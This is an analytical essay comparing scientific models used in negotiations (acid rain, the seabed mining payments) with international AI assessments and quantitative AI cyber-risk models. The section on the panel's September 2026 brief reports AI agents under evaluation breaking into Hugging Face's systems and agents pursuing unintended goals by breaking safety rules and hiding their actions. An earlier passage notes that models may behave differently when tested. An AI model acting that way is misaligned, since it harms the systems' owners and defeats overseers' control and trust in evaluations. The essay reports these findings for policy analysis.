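The arrangement was still awkward, because members of the MIT team had joined the American delegation and ran a smaller version of the model on an Apple II. The United States agreed that when Koh's group tested possible compromises, only his group would see the results. The delegates had to trust the operators to keep that promise.

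Not everyone was persuaded. Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the conference's committee on the seabed, complained in 1978 that delegates had been drawn into calculations based on "fictitious data" and reduced to spectators. Mati Pal, the UN official who was secretary to Koh's group, objected more narrowly, in a talk published as *Financial Arrangements* (Pal 1979), that calculating a rate of return does not settle what return a miner deserves. That depends on the company's debts and cash, and on how risky it considers the venture. Developing countries thought an international authority would be a safer partner than an unstable government, while miners thought a new and untried authority might be riskier. Pal reported that Koh regarded this as a political question that had to be settled by bargaining.

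### The payments agreed in 1979

The choice between royalties and profit shares was central to that bargain. A royalty is a percentage of sales, which the miner owes even if it makes no profit. Suppose two mines each sell metal worth 250 million a year, but one spends 240 million and the other 150 million. A 4% royalty costs each mine 10 million, which is all of the first mine's profit but a tenth of the second's. A 40% profit share would instead cost the first 4 million and the second 40 million.

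Developing countries expected seabed mines to be very profitable, while industrial countries worried that mines would barely break even. A low royalty with a profit share that rose with profitability could appeal to both, because each judged it by the future it expected. Pal's talk shows that delegates had largely accepted the main types of payment by the end of the 1978 session, so the model probably influenced the rates more than the types of payment.

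In 1979, the United States used the model to test the current draft under 14 sets of assumptions. US negotiators argued that the draft took relatively more from barely profitable mines than from very profitable ones. A Norwegian proposal then partly addressed this. Koh's experts used the Apple II version to test many further compromises, and MIT ran the final tests in Cambridge.

The negotiations became smaller as they went on. According to the outline of a lecture by Koh, he began with about 140 delegations, moved to about 30 experts, and finished with four negotiators, from Argentina, Mauritius, Pakistan and the United States. Shrinking the group may have mattered as much as the model did.

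Under the compromise, a miner would pay $500,000 to apply and at least $1 million a year. It would owe a 2% royalty and between 35% and 50% of its mining profits, with the rate rising with profits. Once the miner had recovered its investment with interest, the royalty would rise to 4% and the profit share to between 40% and 70%. The profit share applied only to profits attributed to mining, because industrial countries refused to let the Authority tax refineries on their soil. Miners from socialist countries, which did not use the concept of profit, could choose to pay only a royalty, at higher rates.

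The report to the conference included MIT's results for six cases:

| First-year revenue | Yearly rise in metal prices | Capital cost | Return without payments | Return with payments | Total paid to the Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 226.5 | 0% | 604.9 | 7.0% | 6.1% | 258 |
| 226.5 | 1% | 604.9 | 9.8% | 8.6% | 429 |
| 258.2 | 0% | 493.1 | 15.4% | 13.8% | 574 |
| 348.5 | 0% | 616.3 | 21.7% | 19.5% | 1,015 |
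| 348.5 | 2.5% | 616.3 | 22.3% | 20.2% | 1,792 |
| 348.5 | 2.5% | 493.1 | 26.6% | 23.9% | 1,964 |

*Money in millions of 1976 dollars. The cases also differ in operating and research costs.*

The payments reduced the return by between 0.9 and 2.7 percentage points, much less than a 25% fall in revenue would. This partly reassured industrial countries that metal prices would matter more than the Authority's charges. Developing countries could see that a successful mine would pay about $2 billion over its life. The terms were still slightly harder on the weakest mine, which lost about 13% of its return, while the most profitable lost about 10%. But the weakest mine earned so little even without payments that a company would probably not have built it.

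Antrim cites a former American negotiator who credited the model with breaking the deadlock by showing that some of the industrial countries' fears and some of the developing countries' demands were exaggerated. Most of this evidence comes from people who built or worked with the model, but the numbers in the table make their account believable.

### What happened to the terms

The payment terms survived the rest of the negotiations. The Reagan administration spent a year reviewing the draft convention and listed many changes it wanted, but none to the payments. Developing countries did not try to reopen them either. In 1982, at the request of the United States, the conference voted on the whole convention, with 130 states in favour, 4 against and 17 abstaining. The United States voted against it and did not join.

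Several other states with mining companies also declined to join. Broadus and Hoagland (1984) describe a second set of legal rules that developed alongside the convention, based on national mining laws and arrangements among the states that had them. The likely miners' governments rejected the seabed regime for reasons other than payments, so the agreement on payments was not enough to bring them in.

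In 1994, governments revised the regime to bring in the industrial countries. They dropped the detailed payment schedule and kept only general principles, including that payments should be fair to both sides, simple, and similar to those for mining the same metals on land. No miner had ever paid under the 1979 terms, so nobody found out whether the model's forecasts were right.

The Authority later hired another MIT laboratory to work out a new system. MIT's *Development of an Economic Model* (2022) compares how different payment rules affect miners and the Authority. In slides for the Authority, MIT (2022) lists several possible tests of fairness, such as meeting a revenue target and staying within the norms for mines on land. The question that Pal thought no calculation could answer is therefore open again. Berman, Owley and Broad (2026) report that the Authority was still negotiating its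 rules for commercial mining.

### Joint authorship and control

Joint work did not secure agreement between the United States and Canada, and the seabed delegates agreed on payments without joint authorship of the model. These two cases can't show how much joint authorship matters in general, because they also differed in what was at stake. Midwestern power companies would soon have had to pay for emission cuts, whereas the seabed delegates were dividing the profits of an industry that did not yet exist.

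The two scientific efforts also differed in how much the parties had to agree on. The US-Canada groups had to write joint conclusions, so either side could block a finding it disliked. The seabed delegates never had to agree on the future price of nickel, because they could test each proposal at high and low prices and look for terms they could accept at both. They did not help write the code, but they chose the proposals, questioned the model's builders and could change the assumptions, which gave them much of the control that joint authorship is supposed to provide.

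Nyhart nevertheless came to favour building models jointly. Nyhart and Dauer (1986), in *A Preliminary Analysis of the Uses of Scientific Models in Dispute Prevention*, call the seabed model "ordained", meaning that the parties accept it without having made it. They warn that such a model may do little to bind parties who did not help develop it. The American rejection of the convention isn't good evidence for this, since the payments were not among the stated objections. Nyhart and Samarasan (1987), in *The Elements of Negotiation Management*, propose as a hypothesis to test that people who help build a model understand the problem better and feel that the process belongs to them.

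In *The computer as mediator* (Sebenius 1982), the economist who had brought the model to the American delegation suggests that an independent model also lets negotiators say the analysis convinced them, which is easier than conceding to an opponent. But Sebenius also warns that models may be irrelevant where the parties' basic values conflict. This warning fits the US-Canada talks fairly well, since Congress could not have determined from even a perfect count of acid lakes how much Midwestern electricity customers should pay to save them.

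## International scientific assessments of AI

Governments discussing AI have two international assessments of the evidence, but no shared model like RAINS or the seabed mining model. The assessments are the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned, and the reports of a United Nations panel. Both are closer to the ozone panels' work than to a model. Independent experts write them, and the wording does not need government approval. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

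### The International AI Safety Report

Britain commissioned the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI in November 2023 at its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) recounts that the British government set the procedures by itself and gave the chair full editorial control. Representatives of 30 nations, the EU and the UN could comment on drafts and record a dissent. Ireland's representative objected that the tone of the May 2024 interim report was too negative. Ireland could publish that objection but could not change the text.

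*International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second full edition, came out on 3 February 2026. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), over 100 experts contributed to the report and had full discretion over its content. Governments took part through an advisory panel, to which 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated one representative. The secretariat belongs to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

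The report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many different tasks. It describes what they can do, the risks they pose and the state of safeguards. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the experts make no specific policy recommendations.

The first edition relied entirely on published sources, with no way to use classified or company data. Pouget and colleagues considered this a serious limit, because much of the latest information about AI capabilities belongs to the companies. Acid rain modellers could get data more easily, because governments reported their emissions and EMEP's stations measured deposition.

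### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from governments. They produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and shorter briefs on subjects they choose. They synthesise existing research and may not prescribe policy. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, so governments negotiating over autonomous weapons could not ask it for an assessment.

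The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write something for a UN meeting in July. They split into seven working groups, held more than 60 online meetings and spent three days together in Madrid. The panel (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, leaving wide consultation with outside experts until afterwards. In a June briefing, Bengio said only that the panel might set up a mechanism for this consultation, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The first full annual report is due in time for a meeting in May 2027.

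Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund, have given the panel money or in-kind support. A UN office coordinates its secretariat but doesn't direct its scientific work. At the June briefing, Bengio asked governments to pay for more in-person meetings. The panel doesn't yet have compulsory contributions like those that pay for the EMEP centres.

### How states voted

The General Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution by consensus, which the European Union's representative welcomed as a strong signal, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States demanded a recorded vote on another text that day, but not on this one.

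The United States took a different position when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and asked for a vote, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to Newsday.

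Ukraine supported the panel but had serious reservations about the Russian expert, who it said had links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so a state could not reject just one of them.

China supported the panel, and its representative asked for capacity-building to be treated as a core issue, meaning help for countries that lack the computing power, skills and institutions to develop or regulate AI. China is also setting up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it by July, none of them Western.

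The panel has two American and two Chinese members, although the US government objects to it. American scientists can therefore influence the findings, but their government has not committed to using them. The number of votes understates how much this matters for AI, because most of the largest AI computers are in the United States.

### What a negotiator could use

The preliminary report is most useful for identifying who would have to join an agreement. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China had 15%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. An agreement that included both countries would cover about 90% of this computing power and 88% of these models, but would have a large gap if either stayed out. The computing figures exclude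 clusters that their owners have kept secret.

The supply chain is even more concentrated. The panel names three companies that each hold at least 80% of the world market for one step: ASML of the Netherlands for the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC of Taiwan for making leading chips, and Nvidia of the United States for designing them. Governments that want something to count or inspect could start with these companies, much as the ozone negotiators could start with a few large CFC producers.

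The panel finds weaknesses in tests of the models themselves. Companies largely design the tests of their own products, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Some developers have held back models that exceeded a risk threshold, but the developers set these thresholds and nobody outside verifies them. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. A treaty that relied on test scores would have to address these problems. It would also need a separate approach to open-weight models, which anyone can download, because a developer can't withdraw one after release.

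The panel also lists questions it could not answer. AI is making it easier for people without expertise to develop biological weapons, but the panel says the extent of the risk is poorly understood. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found little evidence of how well they work.

Neither assessment contains the kind of calculation that the acid rain delegates had. If a government proposed that outside experts must test every large model before release, its delegates could learn from the two reports why this might help, but not how much it would reduce the risk, what it would cost each country, or whether a weaker rule would achieve nearly as much. The experts have not agreed on a figure for the present risk either, so there is no baseline for measuring an improvement.

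Costs may be the hardest of these to supply. Most of the cost of a sulphur limit was the price of equipment, which IIASA could estimate from existing power stations. Much of the cost of slowing or restricting AI would be lost benefits. The panel can't yet say with confidence whether the time AI saves on individual tasks increases growth across the economy. One study it cites found a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs or wages. Two governments could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about what a restriction would cost them.

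Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, also object to the panel's evidence. The panel criticises companies for assessing themselves, yet it bases many of its own claims about capabilities on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this. The objection is fair, but the panel has no power to demand data, so it is hard to see what else it could have used.

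### The brief of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The AI panel assessed the incident in its first thematic brief, released on 21 September. That was at least 60 days after the breach, which came up at a Brookings Institution discussion on 23 July, but it is very fast for an international scientific body. The AI panel could start work on its own initiative, whereas the ozone panels began investigating the unexplained CFC-11 emissions in 2018 after the treaty's parties asked them to. In July, the AI panel had suggested the environment, child safety and governance instruments as subjects for its briefs.

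The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), states that researchers had long expected such a loss to require three things: a goal the system's developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows the system to do so. The panel found all three present together in a real system. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

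The panel gave two explanations of what went wrong. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, and a commitment to better security around tests would address this. The other, which the panel considered more serious, is that the way companies now train agents can give them unintended goals, which the agents may pursue by deliberately breaking safety rules and hiding what they are doing. Addressing this might require governments to agree on how companies train and monitor agents. The panel did not settle how much each problem contributed.

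A quick brief makes it harder for negotiators to set an incident aside, as they did with the Antarctic ozone hole in 1987, but it gives the UN's AI panel less time to check its conclusions. The panel released this brief as an advance unedited version for the annual gathering of world leaders in New York. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

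### The climate panel as a model

Many proposals for an AI assessment use the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a starting point. Scientists write its long reports, but representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Governments also help choose the questions, review the drafts and set the rules of procedure.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
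|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | General-purpose AI, mainly its risks | Non-military AI, benefits as well as risks | Climate change |
| Who writes | Over 100 experts led by one chair | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly | Scientists in working groups |
| What governments can do | Nominate advisers, who comment | Vote on the members and question the co-chairs | Shape the questions, review drafts and approve the summary |
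| Time between main reports | About a year | A year | Five to seven years |

The most obvious difficulty is how quickly AI changes. One study that the UN panel cites found that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become 3.3 to 8 times as long in the year between two annual reports. Over a six-year cycle, even the slower rate would make them more than 1,000 times as long. The trend may not last that long, but an AI report written on the IPCC's schedule would probably describe systems that people had stopped using.

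Defenders of the long cycle usually say that it leaves time for extensive review. Oweke argues that this is why the finished reports stand up to scientific scrutiny. The UN panel gave up most of that time, and its preliminary report went to governments before the panel had consulted widely with outsiders.

Critics also accuse the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions about the effects of climate change for the sake of political compromise, a charge Pouget and colleagues mention. Compromise is most likely to distort an assessment where the evidence is uncertain, for example when authors assign likelihoods to future scenarios, and many questions about AI are uncertain in this way.

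Defenders can reply that governments approve only the summary, while the scientists remain responsible for the underlying assessment. Approving each line also makes it harder for a government to dismiss the findings later. Pouget and colleagues credit this procedure with getting the IPCC's conclusions directly into national and international policies.

Scientific panels remain cautious even without governments. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the UN panel with Bengio, told the General Assembly in June that 40 scientists who must agree end up building towards the centre, so governments would be getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Tucker and colleagues object that readers can't see what this compromise left out. The panel is supposed to document disagreement as well as consensus, but its report offers a broad consensus and a disclaimer that no member need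 endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing the competing views and the strength of the evidence for each. Negotiators could then test a proposal against more than one view of the risk, as the seabed delegates did with high and low metal prices.

### An independent panel or one that governments own

In 2024, before the UN had decided what to create, Pouget and colleagues proposed two bodies. Their ideas came from a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford research group held that July. The UN would run a broad assessment over several years, with governments deeply involved, as in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a narrower annual report on the risks of the most advanced systems. The UN assessment would gain political support and the annual report would keep up with the technology, because Pouget and colleagues thought no single process could do both.

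The UN instead created an independent panel that reports every year. There are now two assessments run by experts and none that governments own. The 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues lists at least three members of the UN panel, besides Bengio, as contributors. The two assessments largely agree, but because they share experts, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from separate groups.

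Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the discussion of AI risk and still fail to gain the legitimacy that government participation brings. The dilution has not happened so far. Tucker and colleagues complain instead that the panel gives advanced AI and catastrophic risk more prominence than the harms of existing systems, and that this reflects the research interests of its best-known members. The American vote supports the warning about legitimacy, although a government hostile to UN involvement in AI might also have rejected an intergovernmental panel.

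Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN negotiations on AI. Those countries wanted governments to have a greater say in nominating experts and some way to guide the panel's administration and governance. Richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any way to influence the panel. A country that can't build or inspect advanced AI has little reason to trust a group of experts it can't question, while a panel that takes guidance from governments may avoid findings those governments dislike. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the developing countries were worried about the panel's legitimacy and the richer ones about its credibility.

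The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which scientists draft the annual report and a separate advisory council then reviews it. Under the ozone treaty, governments appoint the technology panel's members and ask it questions but do not change its reports. The UN's AI panel is closest to the ozone arrangement, except that no treaty obliges governments to do anything with its answers.

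The negotiators agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of the technology industry. Oweke doubts that it is, since four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The ozone technology panel deliberately included industry experts but made them disclose their interests. In July, Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations of interest from the AI panel's members and no figures for what each donor gave. They stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Dignum, one of the critics, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

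The resolution does not specify how the panel should set its rules. Oweke attributes this omission to political expediency, because governments could not agree on more detailed principles. In February, Britain's representative urged the new members to decide how they would handle evidence and disagreement and to publish those procedures. Five months later, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for a published method.

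Independence was probably the only workable choice given the deadline. If 193 governments had needed to approve the summary line by line, a government that considered the exercise illegitimate could have delayed it beyond July. But because governments did not approve the findings, they can ignore them with few consequences.

### The Geneva dialogue

The General Assembly had created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution as the panel, partly to give governments a place to discuss the panel's findings. Its first session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who emphasised AI adoption and economic growth.

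The panel presented its report to the full meeting. Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies, saying this would politicise the evidence. At a press conference recorded in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, then cited the report's conclusion that countries need sustained investment in their capacity to shape, evaluate and deploy AI.

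It is hard to show that the panel's findings changed what governments wanted. The panel released its report five days before the session, after six months of consultations that had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments had already ranked capacity-building first in those consultations, while most other groups ranked safety first. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement from the summary by the dialogue's co-chairs: the promise of AI alongside its risks, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The summary's emphasis on capacity rather than mere access closely matches the panel's report, but it also matches what governments had been asking for.

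Some participants in the Brookings discussion viewed the report more favorably and thought it had helped the UN move beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Some saw Geneva as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found the talks abstract. The participants spoke anonymously, so readers can't tell which of them had a stake in the UN process.

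The dialogue was not a negotiation and placed no new obligations on governments. Griselda López of El Salvador, one of its co-chairs, said that the panel's report and the co-chairs' summary would form the basis for the second session, in New York in May 2027. By then, governments will have had the preliminary report for ten months, compared with five days at the first session. The dialogue has no mandate to meet again after the second session, although the panel's members will serve until February 2029.

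## AI risk models: what exists and what a treaty model would need

An AI risk model is a structured estimate of how likely and how severe a harm from AI is, built from the steps that lead to it. Such a model might let a negotiator calculate what a proposed rule would achieve, which neither the UN panel's report nor the International AI Safety Report does. The most detailed published models deal with cyberattacks, partly because there are records of many attacks from before AI was much use to criminals.

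AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are simpler than risk models. A developer tests whether its AI system can do something dangerous, and adds safeguards if it can. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue that such thresholds are popular partly because reliable risk estimates are lacking. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the companies' cyber thresholds and found that many depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". One exception is the developer Magic, whose threshold includes a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find an unknown software flaw or break critical infrastructure.

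The damage an AI system could do depends not only on its capabilities but also on who uses it, whom they attack and how well the victims defend themselves, so even a precise capability threshold doesn't measure risk.

### Scenario-based estimation

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method with six steps. The modellers start by choosing scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a way of attacking. They then split each scenario into four factors:

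annual damage = number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

To estimate the chance of success, they break the attack into stages, such as entering the network, gaining administrator rights and encrypting the files. The attack fails if any stage fails, so

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of completing one stage after completing the one before. Small improvements therefore compound. If an attack has nine stages and each works 75% of the time, 7.5% of attacks succeed. If AI raises every stage to 80%, 13.4% succeed.

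In the third step, the modellers use crime statistics, past cases and expert advice to estimate a baseline, which is the damage attackers would do without useful AI. They then choose an indicator of AI capability, usually a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). In the fifth step, they ask experts to estimate each factor again, supposing that attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts discuss their reasons as a group and then revise their answers.

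Finally, a computer combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value for each factor from the range one expert considers plausible, then multiplies the values. After many thousands of draws across all the experts, the results form a distribution of possible annual damage. Because the experts tied their estimates to benchmark tasks, the modellers can look up the risk from a new AI system by its benchmark score, without asking the experts again.

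In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make 2 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does 10 million in damage. The baseline is 100 × 2 × 0.05 × 10 million = 100 million a year. With AI, the groups make 3 attempts each and 8% succeed, so the damage is 100 × 3 × 0.08 × 10 million = 240 million a year. If experts can only narrow the success rate with AI to between 6% and 15%, the damage is between 180 and 450 million a year.

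Suppose a safeguard would bring the groups back to 2 attempts a year. It would prevent a third of the damage whatever the success rate is, so it would always prevent more than a safeguard that stops a quarter. But it could save anywhere from 60 to 150 million a year, depending on the success rate. If it cost 100 million a year, it would be worth the money at a success rate of 15% but not at 6%. A model with wide ranges can therefore rank proposals fairly well and still leave governments unsure whether any of them is worth paying for.

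### What the 2025 cyber study estimated

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur sending phishing emails to a leading state stealing weapons designs.

The study used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of about 40 hacking exercises, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real software flaws, and the modellers counted only the tasks in which the AI has to find the flaw itself. Neither benchmark suits every factor. For example, neither tests how well an AI negotiates a ransom. The modellers linked ransom payments to Cybench because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well attackers could encrypt a victim's files.

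The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to consider about ten factors at five levels of AI capability, twice, so the nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. In these attacks, criminals steal a firm's data, encrypt its files and demand payment. For the other eight scenarios, the modellers relied on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in the role of five invented specialists. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the humans. One human expert checked the simulated answers for implausible values.

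The baseline for the ransomware scenario was 10 groups each making 200 attacks a year. Of these attacks, 6.4% succeeded, at a cost of about $0.8 million each, for a total of roughly $102 million a year. Most of that is for recovery, since the modellers assumed that only 30% of victims pay the ransom.

| Small-firm ransomware | Without useful AI | With the AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
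|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 4–58 | 5–64 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 71–588 | 72–712 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 0.4–15% | 1.3–18% |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.65 million | $0.28–1.8 million | $0.38–1.5 million |
| Total damage per year | $102 million | $8.8 million–$1.75 billion | $30 million–$2.9 billion |

*The first column gives best guesses. The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the simulated experts' estimates.*

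The top of the range for total damage with the AI of October 2025 is about 200 times the bottom. In IIASA's 2001 analysis of RAINS, the top of the equivalent range for Europe's unprotected ecosystems was only eight times the bottom. The low end of the AI range is also well below the baseline, so the estimates don't rule out that AI makes no difference in this scenario.

The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups' estimates of the chance of completing each stage of an attack differed by an average of 6% or less, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Nobody knows which group is more accurate.

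Both groups also gave some answers that are hard to defend. One human expert gave an estimate of a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less damage from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though they had been told it could also solve all the easier ones.

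With the AI of October 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the decreases. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, and they gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average by removing the most expensive outcomes. The second reason is an artefact of the method, so these two results are weak evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

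The modellers assumed that attackers can get past every safeguard on an AI system and that defenders don't improve their security in response, and both assumptions raise the study's estimates. The published BountyBench scores were already out of date, which lowers the estimates by making the AI of the time look weaker than it was. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide to the present. The modellers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and offer them mainly so that other experts can say where they disagree.

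### Bayesian networks for risk thresholds

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, start from the decision a government or company has to make. They propose using a Bayesian network to estimate how likely it is that AI has pushed a risk past an agreed threshold. The network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, and each arrow means that one variable affects the likely values of another.

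To build a network, the modellers write the threshold in words and break it down into variables they can measure. They decide which variables influence which, and fill in the probabilities from tests of AI systems, crime data and expert opinion. The last variable is the threshold itself, which might have the states low, medium, high and intolerable. When new evidence arrives, the computer recalculates every probability in the network.

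Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing. Their variables include how realistic the messages are, how well attackers tailor them to each victim, how much of the work AI can automate and how many attacks there are. For tailoring, they cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in messages that AI had researched and written, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. For the number of attacks, they cite an industry count that rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. The count doesn't show how much of the rise was due to AI, so the network has to represent that uncertainty too.

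A tiny invented network shows how the updating works. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a new AI system can write phishing messages as well as a professional. If it can, the chance of intolerable losses is 40%, and if it can't, 5%. The overall chance is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 15.5%. The system then passes a test that 90% of capable systems pass, but also 20% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is capable rises to

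(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 66%

and the chance of intolerable losses rises to about 28%. If the parties had agreed to act at 25%, the test result would oblige them to act.

The network can also be used to infer likely causes from an outcome. If intolerable losses occurred before anyone had run the test, the chance that the system was capable would be 0.12 ÷ 0.155, or 77%. Investigators could use this to decide where to look first. A government could change one probability at a time to find out which safeguard would reduce the risk most.

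Real networks are much harder to fill in. Jackson and colleagues give the number of phishing attacks four possible states. If that number depended on five other variables with four states each, the modellers would need a separate set of probabilities for each of 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it has trouble representing attackers who change their methods in response to changes in defenders' methods. Someone also has to decide which losses are intolerable and how high a chance of them is too high. Jackson and colleagues call the first a question for society, not statistics, and the same is true of the second.

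The two methods overlap, since Murray and colleagues also store their scenarios as Bayesian networks. But scenario-based estimation gives damage per year, which is useful for comparing proposals, while a threshold network gives the probability that a limit has been crossed, which is useful for a rule about when to act.

Other risks have less developed models. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps the steps from hazard to harm for six kinds of catastrophe, including biological weapons and loss of control, but does not quantify them. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, borrow methods from nuclear and aerospace safety and place each risk in a broad band instead of giving it a precise probability. Broad bands are better suited to thin evidence, but negotiators could hardly use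 them to tell a strong proposal from a slightly weaker one.

### A part-by-part comparison with RAINS

Every part of the RAINS calculation has a counterpart in AI, as do the EMEP stations used to check it, though the similarity is often loose.

| Acid rain | What it gave negotiators | Nearest AI equivalent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Tonnes of sulphur from each country | Benchmark scores of AI systems | A unit that adds up across systems and countries |
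| Source-receptor matrix | How much of each country's sulphur lands in each place | The chain of steps from an AI capability to damage | Any information on countries |
| Critical load | The deposition an ecosystem can take without long-term damage | Risk thresholds, such as $1 billion in damage | A physical limit to derive them from, and agreement on the level |
| Cost curve | The cheapest way to reach each level of emissions | Estimates of which steps in an attack matter most | The price of each safeguard and how much risk it removes |
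| Monitoring network | Measurements from stations across Europe | Incident databases and companies' reports on misuse | Common reporting rules and a record of AI's part in each incident |

Quantities of sulphur can be added together, but AI benchmark scores cannot, because two systems that each solve half of a benchmark are not equivalent to one that solves all of it. Computing power can be added, and the EU's AI Act uses it to decide which AI models to treat as high-risk. But Raman and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to measure it, and it does little to predict how criminals will use the finished system.

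Setting a critical load involves choices, but the result is based on soil or water chemistry. AI thresholds have no such basis. A California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The developer xAI uses the same dollar figure but 100 deaths. Both specify the severity of the harm but give no numerical probability. Aviation may be a better guide here than acid rain, because people chose its safety limit rather than deriving it from nature. American regulators require that failures likely to bring down an aircraft happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

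The cost curve is the weakest match. The cyber study left out both safeguards and better defences, but it explains that its result could be multiplied by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. In the invented example, suppose a safeguard keeps AI away from half of the 100 groups. Those 50 do 50 million in damage and the other 50 do 120 million, so the total falls from 240 to 170 million. That would give one point on a curve. To draw the rest, modellers would need the same calculation for many safeguards and the cost of each, including the value of any legitimate uses it prevents.

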